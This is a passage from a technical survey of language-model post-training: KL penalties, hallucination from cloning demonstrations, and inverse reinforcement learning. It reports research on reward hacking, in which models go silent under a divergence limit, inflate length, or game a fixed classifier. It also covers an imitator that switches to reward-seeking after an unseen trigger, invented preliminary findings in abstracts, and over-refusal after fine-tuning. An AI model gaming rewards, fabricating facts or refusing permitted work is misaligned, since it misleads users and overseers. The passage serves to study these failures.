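The safety argument also assumes that people write the demonstrations. In published recipes, models now write most of them, and some of those models, including DeepSeek R1, learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. A perfect copy of such a model would inherit whatever habits the original's rewards had encouraged.

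A model might still partly imitate its demonstrators after reinforcement learning because of the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues interpret the finished model as a Bayesian update of the cloned model on the reward, so it might still predict human-like text under a condition, such as that the text be helpful. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and treats it as an open question, since training might instead produce an agent with goals. Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not get the condition they wanted. Rewarding helpfulness could produce a model that predicts a helpful AI, or one that predicts an AI pretending to be helpful.

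Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the penalty is a weak safeguard because it holds the policy close to a model of people rather than to the people themselves. Suppose a person would never take some harmful action in response to a certain prompt, but the cloned model, trained on limited examples, takes it one time in a thousand. The clone is nearly perfect by the SFT loss, with a divergence from the person of 0.001 nats. A policy that always takes the action has an infinite divergence from the person, but nobody measures that. Its divergence from the clone is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. At InstructGPT's setting, the penalty for this is about 0.14 reward points, which a modest gain in the reward model's score would outweigh.

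More demonstrations would make the clone more accurate in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem persists in new ones, at least for an idealized Bayesian imitator. This imitator gives some weight to every program that could produce the demonstrator's behavior, and more to shorter programs. One of these programs acts like the demonstrator until some event that has never happened, then pursues maximum reward. Since the event hasn't happened, no demonstration is evidence against this program. If describing the switch takes an extra 20 bits, the program keeps at least about a millionth of the weight of the program it modifies, however many demonstrations there are. A policy that makes the switch therefore diverges from the imitator by about 14 nats when it switches, and by little more afterwards.

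The team looked for this pattern in a real language model, a pretrained Mixtral that had not been through SFT. The agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. The team limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student received a neutral score of 0.5, and the agent's silence let many such replies fit in one conversation. The agent used much of its allowed divergence at the start to switch to silence, and staying silent then added almost none. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably.

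A limit of 10 nats corresponds roughly to making a habit of something the model would otherwise do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly answer a student with silence in anywhere near one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the model of people. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The harm here was only rudeness, and the experiment doesn't show that a limit on divergence from a cloned model would allow a dangerous plan. It does suggest that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token. The same total gives a smaller average in a longer conversation, but the agent was at least as silent in longer conversations.

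Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary clone with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible. When the explanations assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an action that the demonstrator would never take gets a probability of zero, and a policy with a finite KL divergence from the clone can't take it. Nobody has found a practical way to compute this for a large model.

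The proposal would also rule out some behavior that people want. In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter observed that people can reasonably reward a chess win or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps toward it themselves. A policy that stays close enough to its demonstrators to be safe may miss such solutions.

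## How copying answers can teach a model to invent facts

Christiano's objection to mimicry also applies to knowledge. If contractors use knowledge the model lacks, training on their answers could teach it to state things it doesn't know, which researchers call hallucination. In 2023 this concern became an argument that assistants need reinforcement learning as well as demonstrations.

### One question, two models

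Suppose a contractor answers the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" with "Solo". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, used this example in a 2023 talk at Berkeley, which The Decoder reported. Suppose also that one model's pretraining data covered the film, so the model already gives "Solo" a probability of 90%. Another model's data didn't mention the film, so that model gives "Solo" 1% and "I don't know" 30%, and spreads the rest over other plausible titles.

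If each answer counts as one token, the loss is about 0.1 nats for the first model and 4.6 for the second. The update pushes up the score of "Solo" almost ten times as hard in the second model, which hasn't learned the answer. It also pushes down the scores of the other answers, and about 30% of that downward push falls on "I don't know", the second model's only honest answer.

The informed model learns to answer film questions with what it remembers. The uninformed model may simply memorize the title, which is harmless but of little use on other questions. Or it may learn a more general habit of naming a plausible film when it remembers nothing. Developers want fine-tuning to generalize, but generalizing in this way would lead the model to invent facts. The contractor's answer was correct, so more careful fact-checking of the demonstrations wouldn't have helped. Lin, Gao and colleagues,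 in *FLAME* (2024), likewise found that fine-tuning on more factual responses doesn't necessarily produce a more factual model.

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum, had already made the argument in a more general form. Let z be something that the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't, and let p(a|x, z) be the probability that the demonstrator gives answer a to question x. The best imitation available to the model is

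π(a|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(a|x, z),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. Sampling from this formula is the same as guessing z and then answering like somebody who knew it.

Suppose the model has narrowed the title down to four candidates, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If it imitates the demonstrations perfectly, it names each one at that rate and is right 30% of the time. It would be right 40% of the time if it always named the most likely title. Its answers never express doubt, because the demonstrator had none. In one sense the model is well calibrated, since a title it gives a 40% probability is correct 40% of the time. But the user sees only a confident sentence, not the probabilities.

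For the same reason, a cloned model asks clarifying questions as often as its demonstrator did, even if it needs to ask far more often. According to the post, this is especially bad because if the developers forget to give the model some context, it fills the gap with a guess and nobody finds out.

Copying can also teach a model to withhold an answer it knows. This happens when the model knows the film but the contractor has never heard of it and writes "I'm not sure". The post describes this as less dangerous, though it could make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. One dataset can teach a model both to invent and to withhold answers, since a contractor may know more than the model about cooking and less about chemistry.

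Demonstrations written by models can cause the same problem. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate more, because they know less than ChatGPT. They might also learn to decline questions that they could answer but ChatGPT couldn't. This risk matters more now that models write most demonstrations.

### When "I don't know" pays

Contractors can't tell which facts the model has learned, so they can't fix the problem by writing "I don't know" for the ones it hasn't. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023), which writes up and extends Schulman's argument, concludes from this that reinforcement learning is required.

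Goldberg had been puzzled about why reinforcement learning should work better than learning from demonstrations. The common explanation, that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) penalizes harmless differences in wording, did not convince Goldberg because SFT works well in practice. An argument from learning theory was more persuasive. Demonstrations contain only right answers, and a careless teacher can mislead the learner by leaving out important cases. A learner is much harder to mislead if it can propose its own answers and be told when they are wrong.

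Goldberg thinks the knowledge argument is stronger than either, but limits it to questions the model must answer from memory. It doesn't cover creative writing or tasks such as summarization, where the prompt supplies the facts.

Reinforcement learning helps because the reward depends on whether the model's own answer is right. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. Call these R, A and W, and let p be the chance that the model's answer would be correct. Answering pays on average when pR + (1 − p)W is greater than A, which means when

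p > (A − W) / (R − W).

| Correct answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer | Answering pays when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | −1 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

With a penalty of 3, a model that is right 90% of the time earns 0.6 on average by answering, and one that is right 40% of the time loses 1.4. The same rule teaches the first model to answer the question about Han Solo and the second to abstain, and the developers don't need to know in advance how accurate each model is. In the first row, a wrong answer scores no lower than an admission of ignorance, so a guess is worth making even when it is very unlikely to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that post-training makes this scoring mistake.

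Reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it. Goldberg therefore suggested starting with some demonstrations of abstaining. Schulman similarly suggested that cloning can teach a model how to express doubt, question a false premise or admit an error, and reinforcement learning can then teach it when to do so. He thought this was feasible for simple questions, because language models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer.

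RLHF learns its reward from comparisons instead of using one like those in the table. Schulman said that comparisons give no effective signal of how much better one answer is than another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if labelers prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 90% of the time, both gaps in score are about 2.2 points. Answering then gives a higher score on average whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, however serious an error would be. If the labelers can't check the facts and prefer a confident falsehood to "I don't know" 60% of the time, the falsehood scores about 0.4 points higher, and the policy that maximizes reward never abstains. Schulman acknowledged that labelers tend to approve of what sounds right. Long answers are even harder to judge, because there may be a single error among a hundred correct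 lines.

Labelers can also make a model too cautious. InstructGPT sometimes responded to simple questions by saying there was no one answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility.

### InstructGPT as a counterexample

One reader of Goldberg's write-up replied that OpenAI's own results contradicted it. OpenAI published these figures for GPT-3 and its two fine-tuned versions:

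| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts on customers' prompts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

On customers' prompts, training on demonstrations cut the rate of made-up facts by about four-fifths, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled the reduced rate. Ouyang and colleagues give a rate of 21% for InstructGPT, the model after reinforcement learning, which makes the increase even larger.

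Their chart averages over three model sizes. Another reader checked the breakdown by size in the original appendix and concluded that SFT did better only at 175 billion parameters, and only slightly. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the table. If the table's figures are the same averages, as GPT-3's matching 41% suggests, a small gap at one of the three sizes could hardly produce an overall difference of nine points.

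A better defense of Goldberg is that the custom
prompts in question were closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where the answer should use only information from the prompt. The contractor and the model see the same text, so the contractor has no private knowledge for the model to fake. Goldberg had excluded such tasks from his argument. InstructGPT is strong evidence against the slogan that SFT causes hallucination and reinforcement learning cures it, but it provides little evidence about questions that the model must answer from memory.

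TruthfulQA comes closer to that case, because it asks about common misconceptions and supplies no text. On it, the SFT model did slightly worse than GPT-3, and InstructGPT did about twice as well as either. These results fit Goldberg's argument only loosely, because a model can repeat a misconception from its pretraining data without having learned to invent facts. Ouyang and colleagues also call the improvement in human evaluations small, and the smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size.

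Reinforcement learning does not guarantee accurate answers from memory either. Lin and colleagues found that conventional alignment often leads to more false statements, and they traced causes to both the supervised and reinforcement learning stages.

### New facts that damage old ones

Another of Goldberg's readers objected that the argument treats the model's knowledge as fixed. If fine-tuning updates every weight, a model that has no knowledge of *Solo* could learn the title then, as it would have in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models can learn new facts through fine-tuning, but that they then start to get wrong some questions they used to get right.

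Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They asked a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters each short factual question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was always right and unknown if it was never right, and discarded the rest. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts held out of the training data.

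During the first epoch or two, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it went on to learn about 95% of the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell to 78%. When the model was trained on known facts alone, held-out accuracy ended at about 96%. So a model can learn new facts this way, but doing so makes it less accurate on facts it already knew.

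To find out why, the team made up places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. With a million invented places, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the random identifiers never reduced it by more than four. Partly random names fell in between. With 10,000 places, the losses for the four kinds of name were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, and they were larger when the model's internal representations of the names were more like those of real cities.

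Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, in which each place is represented by a list of numbers called its key. Training on a fact about a new place also changes the scores of answers about an old one, in proportion to the inner product of their keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the answer for Milan toward Greece too. A random identifier's key overlaps less with Milan's, so learning a fact about it distorts the answer for Milan less.

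The team takes this as evidence against blaming behavioral cloning, since training with random identifiers also rewarded the model for answering questions about unfamiliar places. That reasoning is sound for forgetting, but the original model could answer all the held-out questions, so the test didn't measure whether the model had become more likely to invent answers to questions it couldn't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied this more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They found that a model's false answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the responses attached to unfamiliar training examples. If those responses are "I don't know", the model can learn to give the same response to other unfamiliar questions.

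Self-distillation reduces forgetting without needing a reward. Kaplan and colleagues train the model for one epoch on known facts and freeze a copy of it. They then continue training the model on all the facts, adding a penalty for the KL divergence from the frozen copy's token probabilities to the model's own. With the penalty, held-out accuracy fell by about two points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also protected the old facts, but the model then learned just 1% of the new ones.

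Both remedies also worked when the training data was 15,000 ordinary instruction examples from Alpaca, a public dataset. Accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. A judge model rated the self-distilled model's responses slightly above those from standard fine-tuning, and the attention-only model's slightly below.

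### Cutting demonstrations to fit the model

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, dealt with bluffing by editing the demonstrations. They started with 3,468 volunteer-written prompts and responses from OpenAssistant. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has four steps:

1. A stronger model splits each response into separate claims and writes five questions about every claim that depends on factual knowledge.
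2. The base model, here Qwen3 4B, answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions draw an answer that supports it and no more than two draw one that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

The rewritten responses kept about 79% of the factual claims. The team then fine-tuned the base model on these responses and compared the result with a model trained on the originals. It also tested an older, simpler filter that drops claims with a low probability under the base model. Each model described 500 varied subjects from the WildHalu benchmark and wrote 500 short biographies. A program checked every claim against web pages or Wikipedia.

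| Result | Original responses | Low-probability claims dropped | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildHalu: share of claims supported | 76.6% | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| WildHalu: number of supported claims | 8,059 | 8,111 | 6,157 |
| WildHalu: refusals | 2 | 0 | 55 |
| Biographies: share of claims supported | 36.0% | 45.1% | 56.2% |
| Biographies: number of supported claims | 5,061 | 5,043 | 2,561 |
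| Biographies: refusals | 4 | 3 | 252 |

The percentages for Recall Rewrite look better than they are, because the model refused to write half of the biographies. The total number of true statements also fell by half, while unsupported statements fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. The biographies it did write contained about ten supported claims each, the same as before, and about eight unsupported ones instead of 18. Some of that improvement comes from skipping obscure people, since Becker and colleagues found that the refusals almost always concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up. But refusals can't explain all of it, because the simpler filter also raised the share of supported claims, with hardly any refusals and almost no loss of true statements.

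The most telling experiment varied only which factual claims stayed in the demonstrations. Every version had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The model refused to write 214 biographies when the training answers contained only claims it knew, 13 when half of the claims were unknown to it, and four when all of them were. The number of refusals in the training data therefore mattered much less than whether they matched the gaps in the model's knowledge. In the first version, most demonstrations about subjects the model recalled nothing about were refusals, while the other versions also included many confident answers about such subjects. This comes close to directly demonstrating Schulman's mechanism, although the experiment covered one model and one small dataset, and the answers made up of unknown claims were also somewhat shorter.

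Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse some requests it should have fulfilled. On a test with questions about invented concepts, the model declined 66% of the unanswerable ones, up from 44%, but a larger share of its refusals were mistaken. It refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, which required no facts.

### Whether reinforcement learning is required

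Goldberg's case for requiring reinforcement learning depends on the premise that nobody knows what the model has learned. Becker and colleagues found this out, imperfectly, by testing the model with questions. Cloning could then teach the model roughly when to refuse, a task Schulman had assigned to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is therefore not strictly required, but the weaker claim still stands that training must use information about the particular model, which a contractor writing alone can't supply. Reinforcement learning provides this information automatically because it scores the model's own answers.

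The later stages of a full training pipeline can have a similar effect. Becker and colleagues tested the public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. After SFT, the model refused to write nine of the 500 biographies, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. After direct preference optimization (DPO), it refused 200 and 45.7% of its claims were supported. After reinforcement learning, it refused 229 and 51.8% were supported. Most of the change came from DPO, which isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense, though it fits Goldberg's broad definition of any method that uses an external score. Recall Rewrite, applied to the same base model with much less data, reached 47.3% on biographies. On WildHalu it scored 82.7%, compared with 78.5% for the finished Olmo model.

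Recall Rewrite takes a lot of compute because it needs ten answers from the base model for every factual claim and a stronger model to judge them. Becker and colleagues recommend it more as a diagnostic tool than as a method for large datasets, and they haven't tested whether its benefits add to those of reinforcement learning. A developer who already plans to use reinforcement learning could get much the same information by penalizing wrong answers, as long as someone can tell which answers are wrong.

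## Inferring a reward from demonstrations instead of copying them

Reinforcement learning requires a reward that scores the model's own answers. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers this reward from the demonstrations, so developers can use the same prompts and responses either as text for the model to copy or as evidence about which answers to reward.

### A classifier as the reward

Most adversarial methods for language models descend from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced for control tasks in 2016. Training goes as follows:

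1. The model writes its own responses to the prompts in the demonstration set.
2. A second model, the classifier, learns to tell these samples from the demonstrations. For any response, it outputs the probability D that the response is a demonstration.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the first model, with a reward that increases with D and usually a KL penalty.
4. The updated model writes new responses, the classifier trains on those, and the process returns to step 3.

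In the ideal case, this continues until the classifier can only guess.

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, explain how this differs from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Let p(y|x) again be the probability that a demonstrator answers prompt x with response y. If the classifier sees equal numbers of demonstrations and samples, the best it can do is

D = p(y|x) / (p(y|x) + π(y|x)),

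which gives log(D / (1 − D)) = log(p(y|x) / π(y|x)). With this quantity as the reward, the model's average reward is minus the KL divergence from the model to the demonstrators. SFT minimizes the divergence in the other direction.

The rule "never do anything I wouldn't do" requires this reverse divergence to be small, and developers can estimate it with a classifier that distinguishes the model's samples from the demonstrations. Behavior that the demonstrators never show hardly affects the SFT loss. An ideal classifier would recognize it with certainty, because it appears only in the model's samples, and the penalty would have no limit. Real classifiers are less reliable, and they can't learn to catch behavior too rare to appear in the samples.

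Step 4 matters because a fixed classifier makes the model overshoot. Suppose demonstrators answer briefly 80% of the time and the model does so 40% of the time. The ideal classifier gives brief answers a D of 0.67 and long ones 0.25, so the rewards are 0.69 and −1.10. If these rewards never changed, the model would maximize its reward by always answering briefly. Refitting the classifier moves both rewards toward zero as the model's share of brief answers approaches 80%.

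The classifier can also learn to recognize who wrote a response instead of how good it is. If GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, the classifier may identify them by their formatting and the verbs GPT-4 often uses, and the model then earns rewards for imitating those. Sun and van der Schaar address this by first fine-tuning the model on the demonstrations, then training the classifier to tell the fine-tuned model's responses from the original model's. Since both come from the same network, the differences should mostly reflect what the model learned from the demonstrations.

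They trained this classifier only once and used it to pick the best of many responses from the fine-tuned model. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4 judged these responses more helpful than ordinary ones 93% of the time and less helpful 3% of the time. A reward model trained on human comparisons did slightly better on helpfulness and worse on harmlessness. But GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favored its own style.

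### A penalty added to the cloning loss

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward without a classifier and, in the main version, without sampling. Their method uses the overall level of the model's raw scores, which SFT leaves free because adding 5 to the score of every possible next token doesn't change the probabilities. Inverse soft-Q-learning, the IRL method they adapted, treats each raw score as the expected total reward after choosing that token. The value V of a position is then the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its scores.

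Let s_t be the prompt plus the response tokens before position t. Leaving out a discount on later rewards, the loss for each demonstrated token is

−log π(y_t | s_t) + λ [V(s_t) + log π(y_t | s_t) − V(s_(t+1))]².

The first term is the SFT loss. The quantity in square brackets is the reward that the raw scores imply for this token. The second term keeps that reward small, so changes in value between neighboring positions have to track the token probabilities. Researchers call it a temporal-difference term because it compares the values before and after a step. Setting λ to zero gives plain cloning.

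In the example about Australia's capital, the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, and the SFT loss was 1.61. Suppose the position before that token has a value of 3.0 and the position after it has a value of 2.5. The bracket equals 3.0 − 1.61 − 2.5, or −1.11, and with a λ of 0.1 the second term adds about 0.12 to the loss. Training can reduce this term by making "Canberra" more likely or by lowering the scores at the next position. The scores at one position therefore affect what the model learns at the position before it, whereas the SFT loss treats each position separately.

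Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and PaLM 2 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on school mathematics, summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, and English-to-German translation. The penalized version performed modestly better than plain cloning on all of these tasks, and the T5 models' responses were noticeably more varied. On translation, cloning had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, of 32.3, while the penalized version scored between 33.7 and 35.7 across the seven positive values of λ they tried. On the smallest sets of news summaries, cloning overfitted and got worse as training went on, while the penalized version did not.

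The inferred reward also correlated somewhat with quality. In a version that added some of the model's own samples, the reward's rank correlation with ROUGE was 0.64 for Reddit summaries. The correlation with BLEU was 0.43 for translation, and the correlation with accuracy was 0.17 for mathematics, where only the final number counts. The same calculation on a cloned model gave correlations close to zero.

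Adding the model's own samples to training made responses more varied but hardly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a language model can't undo a mistake by deleting a token. They tested the idea in a toy maze, where training on its own attempts improved an agent's success rate by more than 11% when it could undo a wrong move, but made little difference when it couldn't. Models that reason at length can at least write that the last step was wrong, so they may gain more from this kind of training than the models in this study.

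### A reward with eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a reward simple enough to inspect. Its method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers: ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the shares of five topics, and its length. The classifier receives only these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward therefore consists of 44 weights and a constant, so developers can check how it treats length, for example.

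GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations by answering 2,000 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset twice, once for an adult and once for a child. Each audience had its own classifier, but a single model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was trained for both. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair in both orders, and pairs where its verdict changed with the order were excluded.

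| Training | Win rate with 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate with 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Inferred reward | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then inferred reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | Not reported |
| Average of the two Gemma ratings as reward | 72.4% | Not reported |
| SFT, then average of the two ratings as reward | 73.8% | Not reported |

With 4,000 demonstrations, copying them beat training on the inferred reward, and doing both worked best. With 500, training on the inferred reward beat copying, and copying first added almost nothing. That is plausible if 44 weights take fewer examples to learn than a whole policy. The reinforcement learning runs were equally long in both cases, though, so the smaller dataset didn't reduce the compute they needed.

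Some of the improvement came from the Gemma ratings rather than the demonstrations. Without SFT first, training on the plain average of the two ratings, which doesn't use the demonstrations, worked as well as training on the inferred reward. After SFT, the plain average made the model worse and the inferred reward made it better, so learning from demonstrations how to weigh the ratings helped in that case. But when Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B, the plain average did better after SFT, with a win rate of 75.9% compared with 61.8% for the inferred reward.

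In another test, with different prompts and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, training on the inferred reward alone won 71.7% of comparisons, against 56.1% for SFT and 66.6% for both, so the best order of training is unsettled. All of these win rates depend on the preferences of a single language model judge.

### Rewards that the model can exploit

In PARED, the first classifier gave length a positive weight for both audiences. Training the SFT model against that classifier without refitting it increased the average response from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then, the classifier rated the model's responses as more like demonstrations than real demonstrations about 92% of the time, but the win rate was 58.1%, far below that of the SFT model. With regular refitting, responses stayed near 648 tokens, which led to the 85.8% win rate in the table.

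When the team removed length from the features, the win rate was between 83% and 85%, with or without SFT and with or without refitting. So the inferred reward alone could beat SFT, and the choice of features mattered as much as anything the classifier learned about them. The judge may have contributed to this result, because model judges often favor long answers and a reward that ignores length does nothing to keep answers short.

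*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write credible abstracts for research papers, rewarding it whenever a fixed classifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, mistook its abstract for a real one. The model learned to exploit the classifier. Its reward climbed steadily, and by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a classifier that kept learning, the abstracts stayed varied, but almost all of them moved into biomedicine, the field of all the real examples, though the prompt had not specified a field.

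However, refitting makes training harder to control. Wulfmeier and colleagues, who also tested GAIL, point out that a language model can end its response at any token. If the reward for each token is negative, the model can learn to stop immediately. When they made the rewards positive, the model often wrote up to the length limit instead. They stabilized the T5 models by starting from a fine-tuned checkpoint and, for news summaries, by adding the SFT loss to the objective, but PaLM 2 remained very difficult to stabilize.

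Even stable training doesn't reveal which reward the demonstrator had in mind. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, note that IRL of this kind can recover a reward r only up to changes of the form

r′(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + F(s_(t+1)) − F(s_t),

where F is any function of the text so far that equals zero at the end of a response. Over a whole response, the intermediate values of F cancel, and the total changes by −F(x), which is the same for every response to prompt x. This ambiguity doesn't affect which response is best, but it does affect which tokens get the credit.

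A more harmful ambiguity arises when two properties occur together in the demonstrations. If every careful answer is also long, a reward for care and a reward for length explain the data equally well, just as a dislike of tolls and a taste for scenery both explained the driver's detour. The model's own samples may not distinguish the two rewards either, until training has made those samples long and careless.

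### Reasoning that nobody demonstrated

If an expert multiplies with a calculator and writes down only the product, the demonstration contains no reasoning for a model to copy. Bou and colleagues tested this case with four-digit multiplication. Their model could reason in writing before it answered, but the demonstrations contained only correct answers. The classifier, another language model, received the question and the final answer but not the reasoning, and its estimate of D was the only reward. The team used the same method for an arithmetic puzzle in Python and for deriving a molecule's formula from a one-line text description of its structure.

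| Task | SFT on the answers | Reinforcement learning with an exact checker | Reinforcement learning with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 44.9% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Molecular formula | 94.5% | 67.9% | 81.6% |

The model could earn the reward for multiplication using its own slower method, whereas the block-stacking robot, trained by imitation, had no such option. The classifier also tended to score nearly correct answers above wild guesses. This partial credit may explain why it worked better than the exact checker on molecular formulas, where the model at first often failed every attempt at a problem and so received no reward from the checker.

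SFT still did best on molecular formulas, probably because that task requires less written reasoning. The results also depended on the classifier's size. On the puzzle, a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters brought the model to only 71.8%, while the result in the table required one with 32 billion.

When the demonstrations include an expert's reasoning, a classifier can learn to reward the reasoning as well. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that such a reward outperformed SFT in most of the settings it tested. It also reports that using the reward to choose among finished answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points.

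A classifier that can't check facts does not stop a model from inventing them. Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles alone. People who had or were working toward a biomedical PhD mistook its abstract for the real one in 55% of pairs, up from 44% before training. After training, its abstracts supported their hypotheses with preliminary findings, which the model must have made up, since it had seen no results. Real abstracts report such findings, so inventing them made the model's abstracts more like the demonstrations.

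### When copying and inferring coincide

An inferred reward can't contain more information about the demonstrator than the demonstrations did, and sampling from the model adds none, so it isn't obvious why inferring a reward should ever beat copying. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that under ideal conditions, inferring a reward first makes no difference. Its main results concern preference comparisons. If the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, and training finds the exact optimum at each stage, then fitting a reward and optimizing it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly.

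For demonstrations, they analyzed a method called SPIN, in which the model learns to prefer each demonstration to a response of its own. In a linear version, every update raises the log-probability of the demonstrations and lowers that of the model's samples. But the average effect of the second part is

Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all responses always add up to one. On average, the update is exactly the SFT update, and the sampling achieves nothing.

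Li and colleagues similarly prove that SFT is a special case of inverse soft-Q-learning with no extra penalty on the reward, which corresponds to setting λ to zero in Wulfmeier and colleagues' loss. A fine-tuned model therefore already implies a reward for every token. To extract a usable reward, they take the token's log-probability under the fine-tuned model and subtract its log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT. Without the subtraction, the reward favors short responses, because log-probabilities are never positive.

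Reinforcement learning on this reward improved four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o preferred their responses to the SFT models' between 55% and 67% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. If a KL penalty holds the policy near the fine-tuned model, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the fine-tuned model by a power of the ratio between that probability and the halfway checkpoint's. The method thus pushes the model further in the direction SFT was already moving it, which could produce the gain even if the reward didn't capture what the demonstrators wanted.

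Swamy and colleagues also investigated why practice departs from their theorems. They trained some models directly on comparisons of Reddit summaries, and others on the models' own samples, ranked by a reward model trained on the same comparisons. The second method's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher. The best-supported explanation was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training then finds a simple reward from limited data, and reinforcement learning needs to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

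They tested this by making judging as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about one point. It vanished when the reward was overlap with a human-written reference summary, because a judge would have to know the reference text, and a model that knows it can write it down. In the original task, reward models much smaller than the policy worked nearly as well as large ones, which also suggests that judging was easier than writing.

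These experiments used comparisons, and Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to demonstrations by analogy. The argument is close to Ng and Russell's original case for IRL, that "avoid tolls" is a shorter description than the right route through every city. PARED's results with 500 demonstrations fit this explanation, since its reward had so few weights to learn. Multiplication departs from the theorems in another way, because the demonstrations left out the reasoning, so SFT never trained the model on most of what it would need to write.

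### Why most pipelines still copy

Li and colleagues observe that learning from demonstrations still almost always means SFT in practice. One likely reason is that the alternatives take more compute. For the largest T5 model, Wulfmeier and colleagues measured about 1.0 second for an SFT update and 1.4 seconds for their penalized version. A GAIL update also took 1.4 seconds, but sampling the responses for it took another 1.8, so the adversarial method took about three times as long as SFT. It also has more ways to fail. For the grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues needed a classifier with 235 billion parameters to train a model with 32 billion.

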